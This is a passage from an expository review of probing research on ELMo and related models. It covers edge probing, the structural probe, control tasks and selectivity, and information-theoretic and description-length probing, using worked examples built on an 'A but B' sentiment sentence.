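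The probe uses learned weights to combine the vectors within each span into one, then passes the result through a small two-layer network that outputs a yes or no for every possible label. It receives no vectors from outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the ELMo vectors inside them. The table compares F1 scores for layer 0 and for ELMo's usual blend of all three layers. The last column shows how much of the gap between the layer 0 score and a perfect 100 the blend closes, as a share of that gap.

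| Task | Layer 0 | Full ELMo | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 66% |
| Type of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 50% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 69% |
| Core roles (who did what to whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 72% |
| Other roles (purpose, cause, negation) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 35% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.3 | 84.0 | 35% |
| Properties of participants, such as awareness (first data set) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 24% |
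| The same (second data set) | 82.1 | 83.1 | 6% |
| Pronouns that grammar leaves ambiguous | 54.3 | 53.5 | none |
| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 55.7 | 77.8 | 50% |

Context helps most with syntax and the core roles, which follow grammar closely because a verb's subject is usually the one who acts. It helps much less where the answer depends on meaning. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", grammar doesn't settle who "they" are, and on such sentences ELMo did no better than its static layer.

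The last row is only an apparent exception, because many of its examples contain a word like "caused" that reveals the answer. Adding an unordered list of the sentence's words to the static vectors recovered more than 70 per cent of ELMo's gain.

Negation is in the group of roles where ELMo closes only about a third of the gap. That figure covers the whole group, so it doesn't show how well ELMo represents "not".

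Much of the syntactic information is local. Static vectors with a window of two words on either side identified phrase types as well as ELMo did. ELMo does better over longer distances. Its F1 score for grammatical relations was only 7 points lower when the two related words were eight words apart than when they were adjacent, while the scores of the window-based probes fell rapidly with distance. A-but-B sentences often involve such distances.

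Because edge probing supplies the boundaries of each span, it can't show whether ELMo's vectors reveal where clause B begins and ends.

### Seventeen tasks, layer by layer

Liu and colleagues used linear probes on 17 tasks and tested every layer of six models separately. The models were three variants of ELMo, two sizes of BERT, and OpenAI's first GPT model, a transformer that reads only from left to right. These are some of the results for the original ELMo:

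| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrase containing the word | 85.2 | 95.6 | 94.4 |
| Phrase one level further up | 54.6 | 81.6 | 76.2 |
| Phrase two levels further up | 41.6 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| Whether two words are linked in the parse | 78.3 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Word's semantic category | 84.0 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| Role that a preposition marks | 41.5 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| Whether an event happened (correlation × 100) | 52.5 | 73.2 | 72.1 |
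| Whether two words refer to the same thing | 72.9 | 71.3 | 68.5 |

The first LSTM layer performs best on almost every task, syntactic or semantic. The second layer does better only on the preposition task, by 1.3 points. ELMo therefore doesn't, in general, divide neatly into a syntactic lower layer and a semantic upper layer.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the upper layer is more specialised for predicting words. To test this, they trained new output layers to predict neighbouring words from each layer's states, and predictions from the upper LSTM layer were more accurate than those from the lower one. Word senses may be easier to recover from the upper layer because a word's sense helps to predict what comes next.

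The first three rows show that a word's vector carries less information about phrases higher up the tree. From the vector for "awful", a probe can usually identify the small phrase around the word, but is much less reliable about the larger phrases that contain that phrase. The but-rule concerns whole clauses, which are often several levels above a given word.

Results also depend on the probe. For the phrase two levels further up, a linear probe scored 67.5, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 78.8. A small LSTM that read the whole sentence's vectors in order scored 85.0, although it had slightly fewer parameters than the probe with the hidden layer. Liu and colleagues concluded that the frozen vectors lack some of the necessary information, and that the LSTM probe was building it from the other words. ELMo's context helped edge probing match phrases that refer to the same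 thing, but it didn't help the linear probe. The choice of probe may explain this difference too, although the two tests also chose their non-matching pairs differently.

### The structural probe

Each of these probes predicts one label or one link at a time. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether ELMo's vectors represent a sentence's entire parse tree. It uses dependency trees, in which a link connects every word except the root to the word it depends on. The distance $d_T$ between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

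Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates this with "The chef who went to the store was out of food". "Store" is next to "was" but four links from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away. The example also suggests why a model might learn syntax from predicting words. The next sentence is likely to describe the chef returning with ingredients, and a model that parsed "store" as the subject of "was" would predict something else.

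A word's vector has to represent much more than syntax, so there is no reason to expect the raw distances between vectors to match distances in the tree. Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear map, a matrix $B$, that keeps the directions relevant to syntax and discards the rest. After mapping, the squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2=\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$$

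Training looks for the $B$ that brings these squared distances as close as possible to the distances in the hand-made trees:

$$\min_B\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_T(w_i,w_j)-\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2\,\Big|$$

The outer sum runs over the training sentences $s_\ell$. Dividing by the squared length, which is the number of word pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. The test is demanding because a single $B$ has to work for every sentence.

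To recover the tree of a new sentence, we calculate the mapped distance between every pair of words and build the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every word with the smallest total distance. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and accept each link unless it would close a loop. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the true links that this tree contains, ignoring punctuation and the direction of the links.

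### A four-word example

Take clause B of the running example, "the movie was awful". In the Stanford scheme that Hewitt and Manning used, the root is "awful". "Movie" and "was" hang from "awful", and "the" hangs from "movie". Suppose that ELMo's vectors had three numbers instead of 1,024, with these invented values:

| | the | movie | was | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector $h$ | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (3, 0, 0) |

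The first number is high for words with a lot of content and has nothing to do with the tree. Suppose also that training produces

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which drops the first number and keeps the other two. For "the" and "was", the difference between the vectors is (0, 1, 2). The map reduces it to (1, 2), and the squared distance is $1^2+2^2=5$. The other pairs work the same way:

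| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance, raw | Squared distance, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| the – movie | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| movie – awful | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| was – awful | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| the – awful | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| movie – was | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| the – was | 3 | 5 | 5 |

After mapping, the three nearest pairs connect all four words without a loop, so they form the minimum spanning tree. They match the three true links, so the score is 100 per cent. The raw vectors would give only two of the three, because they link "the" to "was" instead of "was" to "awful". Linking each word to the next would also give two of the three, because it links "movie" to "was" instead of "movie" to "awful".

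The fit isn't perfect, because "the" and "was" should be 3 apart but are 5 apart. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so this sentence adds $(2+2)/16=0.25$ to the loss. A third output dimension could remove the error. If every link has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between any two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem. This may be why squared distances worked better than plain ones for Hewitt and Manning, who left the reason open.

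Distances show which words are linked, but not which word in each link depends on the other. To find the direction, Hewitt and Manning trained a second map, under which the squared length $\|Bh_i\|^2$ should equal the word's depth, its number of links from the root. The deeper word in each link depends on the other. In the example, the first map happens to give the depths too, with squared lengths of 0 for "awful", 1 for "movie" and "was", and 2 for "the".

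### How much of the tree ELMo contains

Hewitt and Manning tested a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words, several times more than the original. Two of their baselines added context to layer 0 in simple ways. One took a weighted average of the sentence's vectors, halving the weight with each step away from the word. The other passed the vectors through an LSTM layer with random weights.

| Vectors | True links recovered (%) | Root identified (%) |
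|---|---|---|
| None (each word linked to the next) | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo, layer 0 | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0, weighted average | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Layer 0, random LSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 of 12 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

ELMo's first LSTM layer recovers 17 percentage points more of the links than the best baseline, and BERT-large adds another 5.5. ELMo's vectors therefore contain much of the tree, even though the model was never given a parse. The tree is still approximate, since at ELMo's 77 per cent, a 20-word sentence would have four or five wrong links on average.

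The syntactic information this probe measures takes up a small part of the 1,024 dimensions. Hewitt and Manning limited the number of output dimensions of $B$ and found that using more than 64 or 128 recovered no more links, for ELMo or for either BERT model.

The result depends on a strict hypothesis about geometry, so a negative result would only have shown that the tree was not stored in this form. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* explains that a probe tests whether a model encodes something in a form it can extract, which is a narrower question than whether the model has learned it.

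### What a word's vector contains about its neighbours

Klafka and Ettinger measured how information about one word spreads to the vectors of the others in five-word sentences like "The lawyer questioned the judge". For each feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, they trained a separate classifier at each of the five positions on 4,000 sentences and tested it on 1,000.

They chose the sentences so that static GloVe vectors performed at chance except at the word the feature described. So if the vector for "questioned" encodes that the subject is singular, that information must have come from context. They used the upper layer of ELMo and the last layers of BERT and GPT.

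With ELMo and BERT, the classifiers could recover the subject's number, and whether it was animate, from every word in the sentence, though less well from the object. They recovered the subject's gender only about 75 per cent of the time from BERT's vectors for words other than the subject. With ELMo, they recovered gender reliably from the verb and the words after it but, oddly, less well from the subject. GPT's vectors contained nothing about the subject before it appeared, as we would expect from a model that reads left to right, and almost everything afterwards. ELMo generally resembled BERT more than GPT, which suggests that reading in both directions matters more here than the choice between LSTMs and transformers.

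A harder test was to identify which of 30 nouns was the subject. BERT's vectors retained this information throughout the sentence, while in ELMo's it dropped off sharply at the determiners and the object. ELMo seems to carry a word's general properties further through the sentence than the word's identity.

This leaves it uncertain how ELMo handles "but". The vectors of later words might encode that the current clause contrasts with the last one, or they might soon stop distinguishing "but" from "and". The same design could settle this if we took pairs of sentences that differ only in the conjunction and trained a classifier to recover it from the vector of a later word such as "awful". A classifier given static vectors would perform at chance, because the later word has the same vector in both sentences.

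### The same pattern in later transformers

Syntax is most accessible in ELMo's first LSTM layer and slightly less so in the second. In BERT, it also becomes more accessible and then less so, but over many more layers. Liu and colleagues found that performance on syntactic tasks peaked between layers 6 and 9 of BERT-base's 12 and mostly between layers 13 and 17 of BERT-large's 24. By BERT-large's last layer, the score for the phrase two levels further up had fallen from 67.9 to 58.0. The structural probe also works best in the middle layers.

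BERT-large also provides better evidence than ELMo that models encode meaning in later layers than syntax. Its scores peak at layer 19 for whether an event happened and at layer 21 for whether two words refer to the same thing. But its score for semantic categories peaks at layer 13, as early as its score for parts of speech, so the order is only a tendency. BERT-large's lead over ELMo in edge probing is also larger for some semantic tasks, such as 7.4 points for phrases that refer to the same thing, compared with 1.4 for grammatical relations.

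*LMMS Reloaded* (Loureiro, Jorge and Camacho-Collados, 2021) extended the nearest-neighbour test of word senses to 14 transformer variants. The method had roughly matched systems trained specifically to distinguish senses when used with ELMo, and had clearly outperformed them when used with BERT. Loureiro and colleagues found that layers and models differed irregularly, and they got good results from the newer models only by combining information from all the layers.

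Researchers still treat it as a hypothesis that early layers encode syntax and late layers encode meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) tests this in BERT using tokens it calls magnets. If the hypothesis is right, magnets in early layers should matter for tagging parts of speech, and those in late layers for classifying sentiment and answering questions. This division is too simple for sentences with "but", because a classifier has to find the relevant clause before it can judge the clause's sentiment. The but-rule would therefore need both syntactic and semantic information.

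### Coordination, and what a syntax tree leaves out

Conjunct identification, one of the tasks Liu and colleagues used, comes close to the structure of an A-but-B sentence. The probe receives one word's vector at a time and must mark the words that make up the phrases or clauses joined by a conjunction. The linear probe scored 15.6 on ELMo's static layer, 38.7 on the first LSTM layer and 29.1 on the second. The best layer of BERT-large reached only 47.8. A much larger network, trained for the task on top of ELMo's vectors and able to read the whole sentence, scored 87.1. The task is therefore feasible, but the answer is not easy to extract from a single frozen vector.

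This counts against Krishna and colleagues' suggestion that ELMo learns the scope of the conjunction, at least before fine-tuning. It also fits the faint blocks in their map of frozen ELMo. However, the task covers coordination in general in newspaper text, and the score doesn't separate clauses joined by "but" from other cases, such as nouns joined by "and". ELMo might do better on clauses, or after training on sentiment labels.

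Even a perfect score for syntax would not show that ELMo has learned the but-rule, under which the second clause determines the sentence's sentiment. In the Stanford dependency scheme, the first of two joined clauses is the head of the second. In "the casting was not bad but the movie was awful", the root is "bad", and both "but" and "awful" attach to it. Replacing "but" with "and" leaves all these links unchanged, although the second clause no longer overrides the first.

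None of these probes tests the but-rule, because none of their labels records which clause overrides the other. A probe with such labels would also need sentences like "not only dull but endless", where neither half does. Otherwise it could succeed just by detecting the word "but".

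## Controls for probes: how much of the score comes from the representation

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its score reflects what it has learned as well as what ELMo's vectors contain. The usual training set for part-of-speech probes has about 950,000 labelled words of newspaper text. A linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights, and a probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units has over a million. Such a probe could learn to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its usual tag.

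Comparing ELMo's LSTM layers with its static layer 0 answers part of this objection, since a probe can recognise the word from layer 0 too. But an LSTM state also contains information about the neighbouring words, and a large probe can memorise combinations of words as well as single ones. The LSTM layers' gain over layer 0 could therefore come from the probe memorising these combinations rather than from syntax that ELMo learned.

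### Untrained networks

An LSTM mixes neighbouring words into each state even if its weights are random. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used this fact to separate the effect of training from the effect of the architecture. They trained language models of ELMo's kind and compared them with a bidirectional LSTM whose weights they left at random values between −0.1 and 0.1. Their probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. These are its accuracies on parts of speech:

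| Labelled data for the probe | Most frequent tag of each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network scores only three points below the trained model and achieves more than half of the trained model's gain over the crude rule in the first column. It also does well on supertags, a set of over 1,300 fine-grained labels that nearly determine a sentence's parse, scoring 85.4 per cent against 93.1 for the trained model and 71.6 for the crude rule.

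When the probe has only about 400 sentences to learn from, the trained model loses two points on parts of speech, while the untrained network falls below the crude rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough data, the probe memorises configurations of words together with their tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a single state, with about 1,000 words to choose from. The untrained networks did better than every trained one. Training therefore seems to discard some detail about which words are nearby, while making their grammatical properties easier to learn from a few examples.

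The untrained network's first layer scored three points higher than its second on part-of-speech tagging. Some of the advantage of ELMo's first layer over its second could therefore come from stacking LSTMs, regardless of training, although Zhang and Bowman's own language models showed almost no gap between layers.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the probe's capacity to memorise directly. For each linguistic task they built a control task with the same inputs and the same set of possible outputs, but with arbitrary answers. In the part-of-speech version, they drew one of the 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. Nothing in ELMo's training could help with these labels except information about which word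 is which. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the linguistic task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The running example has ten words, eight of them different, so it needs eight random draws. One possible result is:

| Word | True tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| casting | noun | adverb |
| was | verb | adjective |
| not | adverb | noun |
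| bad | adjective | verb |
| but | conjunction | determiner |
| the | determiner | noun |
| movie | noun | conjunction |
| was | verb | adjective |
| awful | adjective | noun |

Suppose we have trained two probes on many other sentences, none of which contains "casting". A linear probe mistakes "casting" for a verb and gets the other nine true tags right. On the control task it misses "casting", "movie" and both occurrences of "was", so its selectivity is 90 − 60 = 30 points. A larger probe gets all ten true tags right and misses only "casting" on the control task, so its selectivity is 100 − 90 = 10 points. It recognises "casting" as a noun because the word comes between "the" and "was", but it can't infer the control label from context because that label is arbitrary. The larger probe scores higher on the real task, but its score is weaker evidence about ELMo because it does almost as well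 on labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

Real probes on ELMo's first LSTM layer behaved much like this. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on true tags and 71.2 on control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the true score only to 97.3 but the control score to 92.8, so selectivity fell to 4.5. Dropout, a common way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, didn't improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised it to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy on true tags.

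For syntax above the word, Hewitt and Liang had probes find each word's head, the word it depends on in the parse. The control task assigned every vocabulary word one of three arbitrary habits: attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Here the simplest probe was bilinear, which means that it scores each pair of words by multiplying their two vectors through a learned matrix. The table compares ELMo's two LSTM layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's own layer 0 vectors:

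| Representation | Part of speech: true | Control | Selectivity | Head of word: true | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 | 84.2 | −4.3 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 6.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 6.2 |

On parts of speech, the second layer scores barely higher than the untrained network. But the control scores show that words are much harder to identify from the second layer than from the untrained network, so the probe must be getting its accuracy from something other than word identity. Accuracy alone could therefore understate what the second layer has learned about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead of 0.6 points over the second may come from easier access to word identity.

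The paper describes the second layer as more selective across all probes and both tasks, but with the bilinear probe the first layer is more selective by half a point. The first layer is also 5.2 points more accurate at finding syntactic heads, a lead too large to dismiss.

Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which may differ from how much it does memorise on the real task. A probe that can memorise 93 per cent of arbitrary labels may still use grammatical information to predict real labels if that makes the task easier. Subtracting control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy therefore doesn't give the share of the score that comes from the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) add in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task for every word in the training data. Choosing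 probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising.

### The sentence already contains the syntax

Pimentel and colleagues also had a more basic objection to probing. Suppose a probe's purpose is to find out how much information a representation $R$ contains about a linguistic label $T$. Information theory measures this as

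$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains of it once we know $R$. No calculation on data can add information about something outside the data. Let $f$ be the function that turns a sentence $S$ into ELMo's vectors. If no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is almost certain to hold for lists of real numbers, some function $f^{-1}$ recovers the sentence from them. Then

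$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;f(S))\ \ge\ I\big(T;f^{-1}(f(S))\big)=I(T;S)$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and ELMo's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain sentence. The proof doesn't depend on ELMo's training, so it also applies to an untrained LSTM or to the list of layer 0 vectors. A perfect probe would get the same score from all of them, so the score would only measure a property of English.

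On this view the best probe is the most accurate one, however large, because any real probe can only underestimate the information. Pimentel and colleagues tested this with large probes on a multilingual version of BERT. For English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A static embedding left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, so context contributed 4.4 per cent of the total. For the type of grammatical link between two words, context contributed 12.2 per cent. They considered these gains small, but they were dividing by the total uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. BERT removed 41 per cent of the uncertainty that the static embedding left about parts of speech, and 55 per cent of what it left about grammatical links.

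Pimentel and colleagues studied eleven languages, and in six of them the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or below. In theory that is impossible, since BERT's vector for a word also identifies the word, but the probe had too few examples to learn how to extract the word's identity. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure how easily a probe can extract information, but they didn't propose a way to measure this.

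*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) draws a different conclusion from the same theorem. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, ELMo might make the information in a sentence easier to use without adding any. On this account, a probe's score measures how much information a probe with its particular limits can extract.

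### Description length

One way to measure ease of extraction is to count how many bits it takes to communicate the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block, of $t_1$ labels, there is nothing to go on, so each of the $K$ possible labels costs $\log_2K$ bits. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the code for the next one, and so on:

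$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels of block }i+1)$$

Here $S$ is the number of blocks and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe assigns after training on the first $i$ blocks. A label that the probe predicts with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits to encode, compared with 5.5 bits for a uniform guess among 45 tags. The first block is a thousandth of the data, and the amount transmitted then roughly doubles at each step. A probe that needs half a million examples to become accurate therefore uses many bits on the early blocks, even if its final accuracy is high.

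Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo using Hewitt and Liang's tasks and a large probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in kilobits, so lower is better:

| Layer | Accuracy: true tags | Accuracy: control | Code length: true tags | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the arbitrary labels than for the real ones, but the arbitrary labels take far more bits to encode. Code length also separates the two LSTM layers more reliably than accuracy does. The first layer was more accurate than the second with one random seed (97.48 to 97.31) and less accurate with another (97.38 to 97.48), but its code was clearly shorter with all five seeds. These results count against preferring the second layer for its selectivity. Words are harder to identify from the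 second layer, as shown by the 717 kilobits needed to encode the arbitrary labels, but parts of speech are also a little harder to extract from it.

A second method, which penalizes the probe's weights directly and prunes units it doesn't need, gave similar results. On the first LSTM layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for true tags, but only to 272 and 260 for control labels.

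Voita and Titov also used seven edge-probing tasks to compare ELMo with a copy that kept the trained layer 0 but had random weights above it. The last column is calculated by dividing the reduction in code length from layer 0 to the untrained layers by the reduction from layer 0 to ELMo's first layer.

| Task | Layer 0 | Untrained layer 1 | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 | Untrained share of the saving |
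|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 216 | 62% |
| Type of phrase | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 680 | 12% |
| Grammatical relation | 175 | 106 | 74 | 82 | 68% |
| Named entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 26 | 38% |
| Roles (who did what) | 381 | 365 | 212 | 245 | 9% |
| Same referent | 60 | 65 | 51 | 55 | none |
| Real-world relation | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 58% |

Voita and Titov say that context helps the untrained model at most half as much as the trained one, which is true when the help is measured by compression ratio. But that ratio rises steeply as codes get shorter. Measured in bits saved, context helps the untrained layers more than half as much as the trained ones on three of the tasks. Simply mixing in the neighbouring words apparently helps a lot with naming the relation between two words that the experimenter has already picked out.

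For phrase types and roles, by contrast, almost all the saving depends on ELMo's training. This is surprising for phrase types, because static vectors with a window of two words on either side had identified them as well as ELMo did. The neighbouring words must therefore be enough for the task, and an untrained LSTM retains a good deal of information about each word's neighbours. But the window had a trained layer to combine that information, whereas the probe has to combine it when the LSTM is random, and ELMo's training has already done much of this.

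### Usable bits beyond the word itself

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to settle whether the first layer's lead was only a matter of word identity. Imagine a vector that records parts of speech only for words like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. It contains what context contributes and nothing else, but a probe would score worse on it than on a static embedding, because most words are unambiguous. Their remedy, conditional probing, gives the static vector $B$ to the probe in every case:

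$$\text{gain}=\text{Perf}([B;h])-\text{Perf}([B;0])$$

The first probe receives $B$ joined to the contextual vector $h$, and the second receives $B$ joined to a row of zeros. If performance is the negative of the average prediction loss in bits, the gain is the number of extra bits per label that this kind of probe can use. All the probes were linear, and the sentiment probe used the average of a sentence's vectors. The "simple" columns give the ordinary comparison, which is the score of a probe with $h$ alone minus the static layer's score.

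| Property | Layer 1, simple | Layer 2, simple | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of link to the head | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the gap between the layers shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01 once the probe no longer needs to recover the word from $h$, so Hewitt and Liang were largely right about parts of speech. For the type of link, the gap narrows only from 0.18 to 0.13 bits, so the first layer does make grammatical relations easier to extract.

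Of these controls, the sentiment row comes closest to testing the but-rule. A choice between positive and negative carries at most one bit, and frozen ELMo contributes 0.17 bits that a linear probe can't get from the average of the static vectors. This agrees with the better accuracy of classifiers built on frozen ELMo. But the figure covers sentences of every kind, so the 0.17 bits could come mostly from "not", or from words like "funny" that are praise in one context and criticism in another. The comparison also lacks an untrained LSTM, which might supply some of the same bits by combining adjacent words. It would be easy and informative to add that control and run the comparison on A-but-B sentences alone.

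### Sentences without meaning

A probe can guess some syntactic links from what words mean. Given "chef", "cooked" and "meal", we can tell who cooked what without any grammar. To remove such clues, *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in parsed sentences with invented words, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". The running example might become "the sprill was not glorf but the drame was threk". The invented words take normal English endings and the parse stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should score as well as before.

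The study trained two kinds of probe on normal sentences and tested them on the invented sentences, using large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and GPT-2. With a probe that learns to reproduce whole parse trees, the share of correct links fell by 15.4 points on average, though BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than the baseline that used static vectors. The structural probe did worse. With it, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignores the words fell by 53 per cent and RoBERTa's by 77 per cent, while GPT-2 scored slightly lower than simply linking each word to the next.

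That word-blind baseline always returns the most common tree for a sentence of the given length. It does well because short sentences have few possible trees. If we ignore labels and directions, a sentence of $n$ words has $n^{n-2}$ possible trees, which is 16 for "the movie was awful" and 125 for a five-word sentence. With labels and directions, a five-word sentence has over a billion.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences can use meaning where it helps, and may not have learned to work without it. Training the probe on nonsense sentences as well would be a fairer test, but they didn't have enough invented words to do this. They didn't test ELMo, which would be a good candidate because it builds its word vectors from spelling and so can pick up a grammatical ending on a word that wasn't in its training data.

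### Where syntactic probes fail

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined which links the structural probe and a more recent variant get wrong in three language models, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Accuracy fell steeply as the distance between the linked words grew. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", placing three words between subject and verb reduced accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Links deep inside the tree were also harder. The predictability of the words made little difference.

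This last result seems to contradict the one from nonsense words because the two experiments changed different things. In "ideas sleep furiously", the word "furiously" is unlikely but still a familiar adverb, whereas "glorf" is not a familiar word of any kind.

A single prepositional phrase could cause parsing errors. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link "moves" to "cat", the nearer noun, so wrong parses outnumbered right ones. Errors were more frequent when both nouns agreed with the verb in number, and somewhat less frequent with BERT, which, like ELMo, uses context from both sides. The probes still recovered far more of the syntax than the raw vectors or a rule based only on distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues think that some of the errors come from the probe's training data, in which most links join adjacent words, but that the language models may also represent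 some structures imperfectly.

These weaknesses matter for sentences with "but". In the running example, the link between the two clauses runs from "bad" to "awful", five words later, with another noun in between. An average score over all links, such as the 77 per cent for ELMo's first layer, mostly reflects shorter links and could greatly overstate accuracy on a link like this one.

### What a linear probe can establish

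*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) argues that even a linear probe can produce a misleading success if the representation has enough dimensions. Given enough random non-linear functions of the input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation where the target was a pair of hidden numbers, a linear probe could recover both almost perfectly from an untrained network of only about 100 units, matching its performance on a network trained to report them.

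To tell the two apart, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction and measured how much of the variation in the vectors the hidden numbers explain. At a width of 1,024 units, the same as ELMo's states, the hidden numbers explained about 20 per cent of the variation in the untrained network, 78 per cent in the trained network, and 99 per cent when training also penalised large weights. They then applied the test to image models. In one, DINOv3, the positions of objects in a drawing explained 18 per cent of the variation, compared with 2 per cent in an untrained copy.

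The figure for ELMo is unlikely to be high, because ELMo has to represent everything that helps to predict a word, and Hewitt and Manning found that the structural probe needs at most 64 to 128 of the 1,024 dimensions. A small share of the variation can still affect the model's predictions. Comparing the figure with that of an untrained copy would be more useful than the figure alone, but no one has yet done this for language models.

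Another test is to train a probe on one style of material and test it on another. When the drawing style changed, probes on DINOv3 lost accuracy, but their lead over probes on an untrained copy of the model did not shrink. ELMo's syntactic probes were mostly trained and tested on the same kinds of text, so we know little about how accurate they would be on other kinds, such as film reviews.

### Which findings about ELMo survive

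In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim about what a network represents linearly must name the model, the layer, the feature and the data to be testable. Whether the network uses the feature is a separate claim, which needs an intervention to test. The best-supported claim about ELMo can meet this standard. In English, mostly newspaper text, its first LSTM layer makes phrase types, roles and the links of the parse tree easier to extract than an untrained LSTM does with the same word vectors. The bilinear probe's error rate in finding heads is 10.3 per cent with the trained layer and 20.1 per cent with the untrained one. The structural probe recovers 77.0 per cent of links instead of 59.8, and the code for phrase types is about half as long. These probes differ enough in design that a flaw in one is unlikely to explain all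 three results.

The first layer's advantage over the second also holds for grammatical relations, but for parts of speech it is too small to support a conclusion. The 97 per cent accuracy on parts of speech is poor evidence of learned syntax, since a linear probe on an untrained LSTM gets 96.3 per cent.

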